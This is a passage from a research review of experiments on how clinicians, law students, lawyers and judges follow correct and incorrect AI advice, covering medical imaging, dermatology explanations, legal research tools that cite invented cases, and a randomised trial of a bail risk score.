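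No patient could come to harm in any of these studies, which probably made participants less careful and so increased overreliance. But participants also didn't face the time pressure and fear of blame that could make clinicians accept more advice at work, so the studies could overstate or understate overreliance in practice.

Using a simulated AI is probably less of a problem. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) and Sánchez describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians received advice written by people, some of it labelled as an AI's. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent whichever label it had. If the label matters little, a real product would probably have misled Dratsch's radiologists too, at least while it was new to them. Some of the automation bias reported in these trials may therefore be a general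 willingness to take advice.

Small samples mainly make the results uncertain. The 45.5% for very experienced radiologists comes from five people, and the copilot study had 13 doctors. Small studies are also more likely to attract attention when chance exaggerates their results, so a famous figure such as 19.8% is more likely to be too extreme than too mild.

Both the copilot and Qazi's first trial used GPT-4o, now an old model. Qazi's second trial, whose authors include Sheikh and Alizai, used ChatGPT-5.1 to test a behavioural nudge on 72 physicians. Newer models should make fewer mistakes and so cause less harm overall, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to catch if they come with better arguments and users are used to the model being right. The model's own accuracy matters less in trials with planted errors, because the researchers decide how often the advice is wrong.

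### What experience and training protected against

Experience reduced the harm in Dratsch's experiment, but only after many years. Radiologists with an average of 5.4 years' experience did little better on wrong suggestions than those with 2.8 years, and even the very experienced group was 37 percentage points less accurate when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right. Experience helped most clearly when the suggested rating was too high. On the researchers' measure of how far such ratings pulled readers towards them, inexperienced readers averaged 4.0 and very experienced readers 1.2. Inexperienced readers were also less confident in their own ratings, which gave them an understandable reason to defer.

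Other studies mostly agree that expertise reduces the harm from wrong advice but doesn't eliminate it. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the errors still misled senior radiologists in about one case in six when they read deliberately manipulated mammography cases with heat maps. In the selective-prediction study, inaccurate advice harmed physicians less than it harmed advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners. The pilot study *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that its participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although they reported trusting these less than correct ones. It contrasts this with a study in which more than 200 dermatologists classifying skin images relied little on the AI overall and followed correct advice more than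 incorrect advice.

Inexperienced clinicians also have the most to gain from correct advice. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a paper on finding collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, cites a Taiwanese study in which AI improved performance most among the most junior readers.

The doctors in Vinas's experiments averaged 13.1 and 10.6 years' experience and made the same errors as the public. They could not use their experience to challenge the label, because the disease and the drug were invented. The very experienced radiologists could compare the suggested rating with thousands of mammograms they had already seen. Experience probably protects clinicians from wrong advice mainly when they can judge the case independently, and much less when they are outside their specialty or the treatment is new.

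There is less evidence on training. Qazi's doctors had spent 20 hours learning about LLMs, including how to evaluate their output, and still did worse when the recommendations contained errors. But every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse. Teaching Skitka's students about commission errors reduced those errors without eliminating them, but Qazi's trial could not have detected a similar benefit. To measure it, researchers would need to randomly assign doctors to take the course or not, then give both groups the same wrong advice.

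## Trials that gave clinicians AI advice with and without explanations

Wrong AI advice lowers clinicians' accuracy even without an explanation. Other trials have tested whether explanations reduce or worsen this effect, and their results seem contradictory. Heat maps made no clear difference in a large 2023 trial, but radiologists made half as many errors with them in a 2026 mammography study. In two other trials published in 2026, step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists, while written reasons gave family doctors no clear advantage and misled members of the public further when the AI was wrong.

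### Heat maps

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. They systematically biased some of the AI models. One, for example, diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI, 61.7% with a biased model's advice, and 63.9% when that advice came with a heat map. The difference of about two points between the last two could easily be chance, and even if it is real, the heat maps recovered only a fifth of the accuracy lost to the biased advice.

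If a model relies on a patient's age to diagnose pneumonia, its heat map should highlight parts of the X-ray that have nothing to do with the disease. A doctor who notices this has reason to distrust the model but, as Fok and Weld argued, still has to work out the diagnosis herself.

The mammography study, led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, suggests the opposite. According to AuntMinnieEurope's description of the method, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms under three conditions: unaided, with an AI's suggested rating, and with the rating and a heat map. The sessions were at least a month apart. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category without telling the radiologists, who saw half of these altered ratings before rating the mammograms themselves and the other half afterwards.

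| | AI rating alone | AI rating with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first: followed the altered rating | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Human-first: gave up a correct rating for the altered one | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Heat maps cut the odds of following an altered AI-first rating by 62% in the raw counts and by 44% after statistical adjustment.

The order of the sessions could explain some of this. AuntMinnieEurope describes the three conditions as sequential. If all six radiologists went through them in the same order, they had read every mammogram twice and spent a whole session with an AI that was wrong at least three times in ten before they saw a heat map. They may have remembered some of the images or become warier of the AI. A month's gap makes remembering less likely, but it would not make them less wary. To separate the effect of the heat maps from that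 of practice, half the radiologists would have to see the heat maps in the second session and the AI's ratings alone in the third.

The way the researchers created the errors may also have helped. They changed the rating, but the heat map presumably still came from the model's original analysis, so the reader could notice a mismatch between the two. When a model makes its own mistake, as in Jabbour's trial, the same faulty analysis produces both the diagnosis and the heat map.

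The least experienced radiologists improved most. The share of altered AI-first ratings they followed fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. But there were only two radiologists in each experience group, and half the mammograms showed cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. The study justifies a larger trial with the order varied, but it is weak evidence against Jabbour's result, which comes from 76 times as many clinicians.

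### Written reasons and the public

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of presenting the same AI diagnosis. The figures below are from this preprint, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*.

In one half of the study, 623 people without medical training looked at photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person had a short lesson and two practice questions, then judged 12 photographs. The AI was wrong on two of them. Everyone saw its answer and a confidence score. One group saw nothing else, and the others also saw a heat map, three similar images or a written rationale.

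| | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays rank in the same order in every column, and the ones that helped people more when the AI was right also hurt them more when it was wrong. This is what we would expect if explanations persuade people without helping them check the advice. The evidence that written rationales did more harm than the answer alone is only moderately strong. After adjustment, the extra loss when the advice was wrong was 4.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3).

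The written rationale has the best result in the last column. Compared with the bare answer, it raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If people always responded this way, the rationale would improve overall accuracy with any AI that was right more than about 58% of the time, although people would also accept more of the AI's mistakes.

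Overall accuracy also gives missed melanomas and false alarms equal weight. With the AI's help, people became 11.1 points more accurate on harmless moles but only 6.1 points more accurate overall. Half the photographs showed melanomas, so accuracy on those rose by only about one point, and most of the overall gain came from fewer false alarms.

The way the rationales were produced helps explain why they were persuasive. One model made the diagnosis. The researchers then gave the photograph and the diagnosis to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, and told it to explain the diagnosis briefly, listing only criteria it was certain of. GPT-4V had no information about how the first model had reached its answer, so its rationale could be plausible without describing that process accurately. Like the arguments in Bansal's LSAT experiment, the rationale also had to support the AI's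 answer whether or not the answer was right.

GPT-4V's explanations rarely cited signs that weren't in the photograph. More often, they relied on features that were only partly present or hard to make out. When the first model misclassified an irregular but benign mole as a melanoma, GPT-4V's explanation cited the mole's asymmetry, a recognised warning sign of melanoma that someone with very little training could see in the photograph.

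People also struggled to tell good rationales from bad ones. Three dermatologists scored every explanation for correctness and usefulness, though they agreed only moderately. When the AI was right, low-scoring rationales raised people's accuracy by 11.7 points more than low-scoring heat maps did, and by 9.2 points more than low-scoring similar images. Sánchez describes a plausible but untested concern that fluent text makes automation bias more likely in medicine, and these results support that concern for patients. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* points out that doctors will then have to find the right diagnosis and also talk some of those patients out of a wrong one.

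### Physicians who had little accuracy to lose

The physicians in the other half of the study seemed much harder to mislead. Xu and colleagues showed 153 primary care physicians 12 photographs of skin conditions and asked them to type up to three possible diagnoses for each. The physicians had practiced for an average of six years. The AI was right about 79% of the time. When it was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected the physicians.

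Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. The researchers chose conditions that doctors find difficult, such as a rare skin lymphoma, and gave no medical history. If the physicians' accuracy without AI was about the same on the photographs that came with wrong advice as on the others, that advice could lower it by at most 11 or 12 points. The public was right about 70% of the time without AI, so its accuracy could fall much further.

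A measure based on accuracy also misses most of the ways a physician could have followed wrong advice. Suppose a physician thinks a rash is eczema, the AI suggests Lyme disease, and it is neither. If she changes her answer to Lyme disease, her score stays the same because both answers are wrong. To detect this reliance, the researchers would need to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

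The physicians also resisted much of the AI's good advice. Their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time with the AI, whereas copying its answer every time would have scored close to 80%. They therefore put the AI's diagnosis first in at most about four in ten of the cases where it was right. They were more willing to list it as a possibility, and the share of photographs for which one of their three diagnoses was right rose from 16.1% to 59.6%. Doctors who set aside this much right advice will also set aside a lot of wrong advice, even if they cannot tell one from the other.

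#### A comparison on the same photographs

The public judged photographs for melanoma and the physicians diagnosed difficult rashes, so comparing the two groups can't show the effect of expertise. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. Participants counted as deferential if they never got a photograph right when the AI was wrong. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among the students than among the physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0).

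This is the fairest test of expertise in the study, but its measure can count lack of skill as deference. Each physician saw two or three photographs with wrong advice. Someone with an 11.5% chance of getting each one right would miss all of them about 70% to 80% of the time without any AI advice, and would still be counted as deferential. The students may have been counted as deferential only because they knew less dermatology.

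The same problem affects a widely reported finding. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* quotes the lead author, Orson Xu, as saying that the people who could gain most from AI are often those it is most likely to mislead. Among the public, deferential participants were right on 65.8% of photographs before they saw the AI's advice, compared with 72.5% for everyone else. But these scores include the two photographs used to classify participants as deferential. If the deferential group scored 40 points lower on those two and the same on the other ten, that would produce the whole 6.7-point gap. The claim may still be true, since inexperienced radiologists were also the most easily misled in Dratsch's experiment.

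#### Did physicians do better without explanations?

HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians performed best when they saw only the AI's prediction. The prediction alone had the highest average, with a gain of 25.8 points in the adjusted analysis, compared with 17.7 for written rationales, but the 8.1-point difference is not statistically significant. The data are compatible with rationales being anywhere from 21 points worse to 4 points better, so this result doesn't justify removing explanations from a hospital's software.

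Written rationales had one apparent advantage for the physicians, whose confidence tracked their accuracy more closely, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without AI. Among the public, confidence tracked accuracy less closely when a written rationale supported a wrong diagnosis. Confidence that tracks accuracy could be useful even if a physician's diagnosis doesn't improve, because she can refer the patient to a dermatologist when she is unsure.

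### Step-by-step reasoning and ranked lists

The best result for explanations comes from radiologists. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues recruited 101 radiologists in the United States, with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience, for *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Each radiologist read short descriptions of 20 published cases, with one or two CT or MRI images per case, and typed a diagnosis for each in their own words.

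One group had no AI. The others got advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct any of GPT-4's mistakes. In the table, a range means the figure differed depending on whether the explanation was right.

| | Diagnosis with little or no explanation | Ranked list of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
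|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of GPT-4's first diagnosis | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Right advice followed | 81% to 90% | 75% to 88% | 91% to 94% |
| Wrong advice followed | 25% to 31% | 63% to 80% | 30% |

Only the group shown step-by-step reasoning made a statistically significant gain. It also did 7.2 points better than the group given little or no explanation, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct GPT-4's errors.

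The bottom row gives little support for that. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw almost none. Their 7.2-point advantage came mainly from cases in which GPT-4 was right. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made it more accurate, so this group received correct advice on 16 of the 20 cases and the other group on 15. The step-by-step group also followed a slightly larger share of its correct advice. Following correct advice produced at least 72.6 correct diagnoses per 100 cases in that group (0.80 × 90.8) and at most 67.6 in the other (0.75 × 90.1), a difference that accounts for at least 5.0 of the 7.2 points.

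There is also little sign that the radiologists used GPT-4's reasoning to judge its diagnosis. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 94.0% of the time if the reasoning was wrong and 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was also right. If they had been checking the reasoning, its mistakes should have made them more doubtful. They may have recognised the right diagnosis from the scan and paid little attention to the text.

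Spitzer and colleagues tried two ways of removing the effect of GPT-4's accuracy. First, they used a statistical model that accounted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, and radiologists still did best with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists may have been more willing to follow right advice in that format, which is useful but is not the same as catching errors. Second, they compared only cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists were right 89.6% of the time with little or no explanation, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with a ranked list, and step-by-step reasoning had no significant benefit. This comparison is fairer but much weaker, because the percentages are consistent with only eight cases and accuracy was so high that explanations could improve it only slightly.

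The gain over working without AI may come partly from extra time and attention. The step-by-step text averaged 189 words, three times as long as the advice with little or no explanation. Adjusting for the time radiologists took and the length of the texts reduced the gain from 12.2 points to 4.6. This adjustment may remove some of the real effect, since an explanation could work by making someone look at the scan for longer. But length alone doesn't explain the gain, because the ranked lists were even longer, at 209 words, and brought no significant improvement.

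#### Why radiologists followed wrong lists

In the trial's most alarming result, radiologists shown a ranked list whose first diagnosis was wrong gave that diagnosis as their own answer 63% to 80% of the time. One might have expected a list to help, since doctors learn to consider several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, and that people who see several named options think less about what is missing. They cite 1978 work by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein on how people judge diagrams of possible causes. GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases. The right answer was second on the list in three of these cases and absent from the list in the other four.

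The kind of error may matter as much as the format. The ranked lists were wrong on seven cases and the step-by-step answers on four, so the groups did not face the same mistakes. The additional errors may have been ones that radiologists would have made on their own. Answers given without AI could provide a baseline, as in the Madrid copilot study. If many of the radiologists who worked alone also named the first diagnosis on a wrong list, the list caused fewer errors than the table suggests.

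Both explanations are probably partly right. A gap of more than 30 points is large, but it comes from a handful of cases and groups of 23 to 30 radiologists. The list format did no visible harm in cases where GPT-4 was right in every format, and Spitzer and colleagues think it may suit more accurate models.

### Seeing the AI first

Xu and colleagues argue that a doctor who already has a diagnosis in mind can use the AI's rationale to test it, whereas for someone without one, the rationale may shape what they see in the photograph. For example, if the rationale mentions an irregular border, a vague edge starts to look irregular.

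They therefore assigned half of each group to answer before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards. The other half saw the advice from the start, then reconsidered their answer with it hidden. The second answers were almost equally accurate in both arrangements, differing by half a percentage point among the public and two points among the physicians. Neither difference was significant.

People did appear to defer more when they saw the AI's advice before giving their own answer. Among the public, the share who deferred was 8.4 percentage points higher on average, a difference that was not significant after adjustment. Among physicians who saw written rationales, it was 19 points higher. Xu and colleagues call their findings on order clear evidence for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. But they divided 153 physicians among eight conditions, or about 19 in each, so a difference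 of 19 points amounts to three or four people. The measure also counts as deferential many physicians who would have been wrong anyway.

Other results on order are mixed. In Pesapane's study, altered ratings misled radiologists about equally often whether they saw them before or after making their own (36.1% and 33.9%). The second figure is arguably more worrying, because it counts only cases in which the radiologist had already reached the right answer. Spitzer and colleagues cite an experiment in which suggestions improved family doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors formed a first hypothesis, but made little difference if they came later. An early suggestion pulls people towards right answers as well as wrong ones, so the better order depends on how often the AI is right. Experiments that test whether it helps to require people to answer first give more direct evidence.

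### Why the trials differ

The task explains better than expertise why wrong advice hurt Jabbour's clinicians more than Xu's physicians. Jabbour's clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own, so they had many right answers to lose, and they lost 11 points. Xu's physicians had few right answers to lose and lost almost nothing. Xu and colleagues favour expertise as the explanation, and the public in their study did lose up to 21 points, but Jabbour's clinicians were also trained and were diagnosing a common hospital problem. Expertise probably does help, as the comparison with medical students suggests, but these trials don't show that a competent doctor working in her own field won't be misled by advice that is persuasive but wrong.

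The type of explanation also matters less than it first appears, since heat maps failed in one study and seemed to work in another, and written reasons had different effects on different groups. Whether an explanation looks worse when the answer is wrong may matter more, as in the laboratory experiments. GPT-4V wrote an equally confident rationale for any diagnosis it received, so the public had no warning in the text when a diagnosis was wrong. In the mammography study, the heat map came from the original analysis and may not have matched the altered rating. In Spitzer's trial, radiologists were shown wrong reasoning beside every wrong step-by-step diagnosis, yet they followed 30% of those diagnoses. Flawed reasoning helps readers only if they notice the flaw and doubt the answer because of it.

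The trials also differ in how accurate the AI was. Xu and colleagues compare their results with an experiment by Groh and colleagues on diagnosing skin disease. Primary care physicians do worse on dark skin than on light skin. An AI that was right 84% of the time narrowed that gap, and one that was right 47% of the time widened it. An explanation that makes doctors follow an AI more closely would presumably strengthen both effects.

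None of this explains why the two groups of doctors treated correct advice so differently. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, Spitzer's radiologists gave the same diagnosis at least three-quarters of the time, and usually about nine times in ten. Xu's physicians put the AI's correct diagnosis first only about 40% of the time, although they knew much less about the cases and had more reason to defer. Some of the gap arose because the radiologists would have reached many of the same diagnoses unaided. The physicians may also have been reluctant to commit to a diagnosis from a photograph without examining the patient or knowing the history. But they were right only one time in nine on their own, so they lost a lot of accuracy when they ranked a good adviser's answer second.

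## Experiments with law students, lawyers and judges

Most of the value of legal advice is in the explanation. A radiologist can use a suggested diagnosis without reading the reasons for it, but a lawyer who asks whether a claim is out of time needs the statute and the cases to persuade a client, an opponent or a judge. She can also look up each citation and compare it with the advice. If explanations help people who can check them, as Fok and Weld argue, legal work should be a good place to see the benefit.

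### Invented and misapplied citations

An LLM can cite a case that doesn't exist, or a real case that doesn't support the point, perhaps because the court decided something else or a higher court has since overruled it. Judges have sanctioned lawyers for filing invented cases, which are easier to catch because a search in a legal database takes about a minute. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hallucination-Free?* that misapplied cases are potentially more dangerous. To catch one, a lawyer has to open the case, understand it, judge its authority and compare it with the claim it is cited for.

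Suppose a memo cites 12 cases. Confirming that they all exist might take 12 minutes. Reading enough of each to confirm what it decided would take three hours at 15 minutes a case, which could easily cancel the time the AI saved. A working link may discourage lawyers from doing this longer check, because they have already confirmed that the case exists.

Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a research tool from LexisNexis, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. It returned a real case by a different judge. Another of its answers relied on the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The answer linked to a different decision, which had not been overruled and described the *Casey* test. A lawyer who opened the link could have found the test there without learning that it no longer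 applied.

Researchers put just over 200 questions to three research tools that search a legal database and pass what they find to an LLM (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). An answer counted as an error if it contained anything false or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools' error rates ranged from 17% to 33%. These figures are for products from 2024 and a deliberately varied set of questions, including 70 on law that differs between courts or has changed and 22 that rested on a false premise. A lawyer's ordinary questions might produce fewer errors.

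Newer tests used different questions and marking, so they don't show how far the error rate has fallen. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* describes a July 2025 test by Vals AI, which evaluates AI products. The legal tools were accurate on 78% to 81% of questions, ChatGPT with web search on 80%, and a comparison group of lawyers on 69%. A lawyer who overruled such a tool from memory would often replace a right answer with a wrong one. Reading the cited case is a better check because it gives her new evidence.

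John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested three consumer chatbots in early 2026 on 60 disputes under Indian contract law. Each chatbot had to give a verdict, a legal authority and its confidence out of ten. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, was wrong while stating a confidence of at least nine in 4 of the 60 cases, Perplexity in 9 and Meta AI in 19. All three had trouble with ten cases that mostly depended on a 2018 amendment, which made courts more likely to order people to carry out their contracts. ChatGPT got seven of those right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. The prompt told the chatbots to answer as a Supreme Court judge would and to reach a definite verdict. John and colleagues accept that this may have raised the chatbots' stated confidence.

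John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had encountered fabricated citations several times rated how often they checked citations at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had encountered none. The researchers suggest that bad experiences lead students to check citations, but students who check are also more likely to find fabricated ones.

### Students with and without AI tools

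*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) examined users' finished work, after they had had a chance to correct the tool's errors. Law students completed six legal tasks with Vincent AI (a RAG tool), OpenAI's o1-preview (an early reasoning model) or no AI, assigned at random. The 127 students came from the universities of Minnesota and Michigan, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*.

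Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with significant gains of 50% to 130%. An earlier trial of GPT-4 with 59 law students found large time savings but little or no change in quality.

LLRX reports that students using Vincent AI submitted about as much invented material as students working without AI, while o1-preview improved the depth of students' analysis but introduced more invented material. Students therefore failed to catch at least some of o1-preview's inventions, which they could have looked up. Vincent AI's better result may mean that students caught its errors or that it made few. Calculating a rate of overreliance would also require knowing how many false statements each tool produced and how many the students removed.

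Two law firms and the two law schools funded the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues. The companies behind the two tools gave the students free access but didn't fund the trial.

### Recommendations with quotations from the file

Among legal studies, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing advice that people can check. A default judgment is a ruling for the claimant when the defendant doesn't respond. In Los Angeles, many of these claims come from companies that buy unpaid debts and sue the debtors. Court attorneys check each claim against more than a dozen requirements, in about four minutes on average. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases where the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment entirely.

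The researchers built an assistant that marks each requirement as satisfied or not and explains why, with quotations from the court file. GPT-4.1, an LLM, first picks out relevant passages. The software then searches for those passages in the original documents and discards any it can't find, before the LLM writes its recommendation. This should prevent invented quotations, although the LLM can still misread a real one or miss a document.

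The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment proved and claim filed in time | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Amount owed proved | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
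| Debtor's address proved | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Ownership of the debt proved | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
| Valid sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
| Sum requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |

On average, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26% faster. Accuracy improved significantly on the first three requirements, where the reviewer has to find a particular fact in a file that averages 55 pages. A quotation with a page number lets the reviewer check that fact quickly instead of searching for it, much as a drawn route makes the solution to a maze easy to check. Proving who owned the debt takes more reasoning, and the time saved on that requirement was not statistically significant.

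Quotations help less when the assistant reports that evidence is missing. No quotation can prove that a document isn't in the file, so the student still has to search the file.

Students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, but unaided students tended to get more of those items right, so the advice caused some overreliance. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone. Few of the medical trials showed such an advantage, although Worledge and colleagues did not find this one statistically significant.

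Most of the improvement came from students rejecting fewer valid claims. The published rates for the first requirement imply that students without the assistant wrongly rejected about 42 claims out of 204 and missed 3 defects. With it, they wrongly rejected about 23 and missed 1. The court, by contrast, granted every request in a random sample of 92, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. The trial therefore doesn't establish how many more bad claims court attorneys would catch with the assistant. They may have more to gain than the students did, because they have four minutes a case instead of ten.

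The trial can't isolate the effect of the quotations either, because no group saw recommendations without them. Worledge and colleagues describe a related experiment by Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints with different kinds of AI help. Highlighting passages in the complaint cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while a summary alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting shows readers the relevant passage in the source, but readers who want to check a summary still have to find that passage themselves.

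### Working without AI afterwards

People who let an AI read their sources may understand those sources less well. Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota tested this in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (April 2026), with about 100 second- and third-year law students. Half used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the outset, and half had it only for a final revision. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, whose author commented on a draft of the paper, describes the four tasks:

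1. Write a memo setting out a legal rule from five supplied sources, in up to 75 minutes. Only the first group had Gemini.
2. Answer six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without the sources or AI.
3. Apply the rule to a new client's problem, in up to 60 minutes. Nobody had AI, but students could consult their first memo.
4. Revise the second memo in 20 minutes. Everyone had Gemini.

The first group's initial memos were 50% to 70% better and took less time, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. Early use of Gemini did not reduce these students' comprehension, and they then wrote better memos on the client's problem. The researchers had predicted that they would do worse without AI.

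In the American Arbitration Association's podcast *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz attributes this advantage to a better understanding of the rule. The advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first memo. But students had that memo in front of them during the third task, so some of the benefit may have come from having better notes. The multiple-choice test is a better measure of what they had learned, though six questions could easily miss a moderate loss of understanding.

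The students also used Gemini under favourable conditions, because the researchers told them to read the sources, check the AI's output against them and ask follow-up questions. The result therefore supports careful, supervised use, and may not apply to an associate who pastes in five cases and reads only the summary. Schwarcz stresses that the trial does not show how years of such work would affect a lawyer's skills.

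The revision task went less well. Weaker memos generally improved, but students who started with strong ones often made them slightly worse. Schwarcz suspects that these students, tired and with only 20 minutes, accepted changes that made their wording less precise. If so, they let the AI overwrite correct work even though they had written the original themselves and could compare the two versions.

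There is also a statistical explanation. Grading is imprecise, so the top-scoring memos will include some that were lucky with their first mark. Those would tend to score lower the second time even without any changes, and the weakest would tend to score higher. Every student used AI for the revision, so the trial can't separate this effect from any damage Gemini did. A comparison group revising without AI would have helped to separate the two.

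### Judges and a risk score

Researchers ran an experiment on real court decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a formula that uses nine factors covering the person's age and criminal history to rate the risks that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A second formula turns those ratings into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond.

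In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases. The researchers calculated the recommendation for every case but gave it to the judge in a randomly chosen half. The percentages below come from their counts.

| | Judge not shown the PSA | Judge shown the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail imposed when the PSA recommended it | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
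| Signature bond given when the PSA recommended it | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| All decisions matching the PSA | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| All decisions imposing cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Judges who saw the PSA's recommendation agreed with it three-quarters of the time (right-hand column), but that rate overstates their reliance on it. Most of those decisions would have matched the recommendation anyway, and showing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. If seeing the recommendation never pushed a judge away from it, then it reversed about one in five of the decisions that would otherwise have gone against it. The overall use of cash bail hardly changed, because about as many people avoided it as a result of the recommendation as received it.

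#### Whether the decisions improved

Judging whether the new decisions were better is difficult because nobody can observe what someone given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues address this problem by comparing the two randomly formed groups.

Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and an unknown number *N* of them would behave well on a signature bond. Without the PSA, the judge gives signature bonds to 750 people, of whom 600 behave well and 150 don't. The judge's errors are those 150 plus the *N* − 600 people who had to post bail but would have behaved well, or *N* − 450 in total. With the PSA, the judge again gives 750 signature bonds, but 620 of those people behave well and 130 don't, so the errors are 130 + (*N* − 620), or *N* − 490. Random assignment makes *N* the same in both groups, apart from chance, so the judge makes 40 fewer errors with the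 PSA, whatever *N* is.

Applying this method to the real cases, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in decisions when judges were shown the PSA. Following the PSA automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, and the difference was significant for missed court dates and new violent crime. The PSA tended to recommend cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. Replacing the judge with an LLM also led to worse decisions.

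An earlier analysis of preliminary data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found that the PSA had little overall effect on judges' decisions, though there were tentative signs that it made judges more lenient towards women and stricter with men it rated as risky.

In *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call this the first randomised field trial of AI risk scores with judges. They conclude from it and other research that judges show no sign of relying too much on such tools. The frequent overrides rule out blanket acceptance, but a judge can override often and still follow the wrong recommendations, and the trial did not find that the judge made fewer errors. The trial is better evidence against the opposite worry, that judges ignore good advice, because the AI's advice was worse than the judge's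 own decisions.

The null result is also weak evidence about a more accurate tool. The recommendation changed so few decisions that accuracy could have risen by only about six points even if every change had been correct. That limit doesn't hold if the recommendation also pushed the judge away from its advice in some cases. Judges might also respond more if they saw a score in every case. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) assumes, rather than finds, that a judge becomes more responsive as she sees scores more often. If the assumption is right, a trial that shows the score in half the cases will underestimate the effect of using it in all of them.

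Judges may respond differently to advice from people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges claimed to consider many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. However, a prosecutor and a judge may agree because they read the same file the same way, so the comparison needs a baseline like the one in Dane County.

### The lack of trials with practitioners

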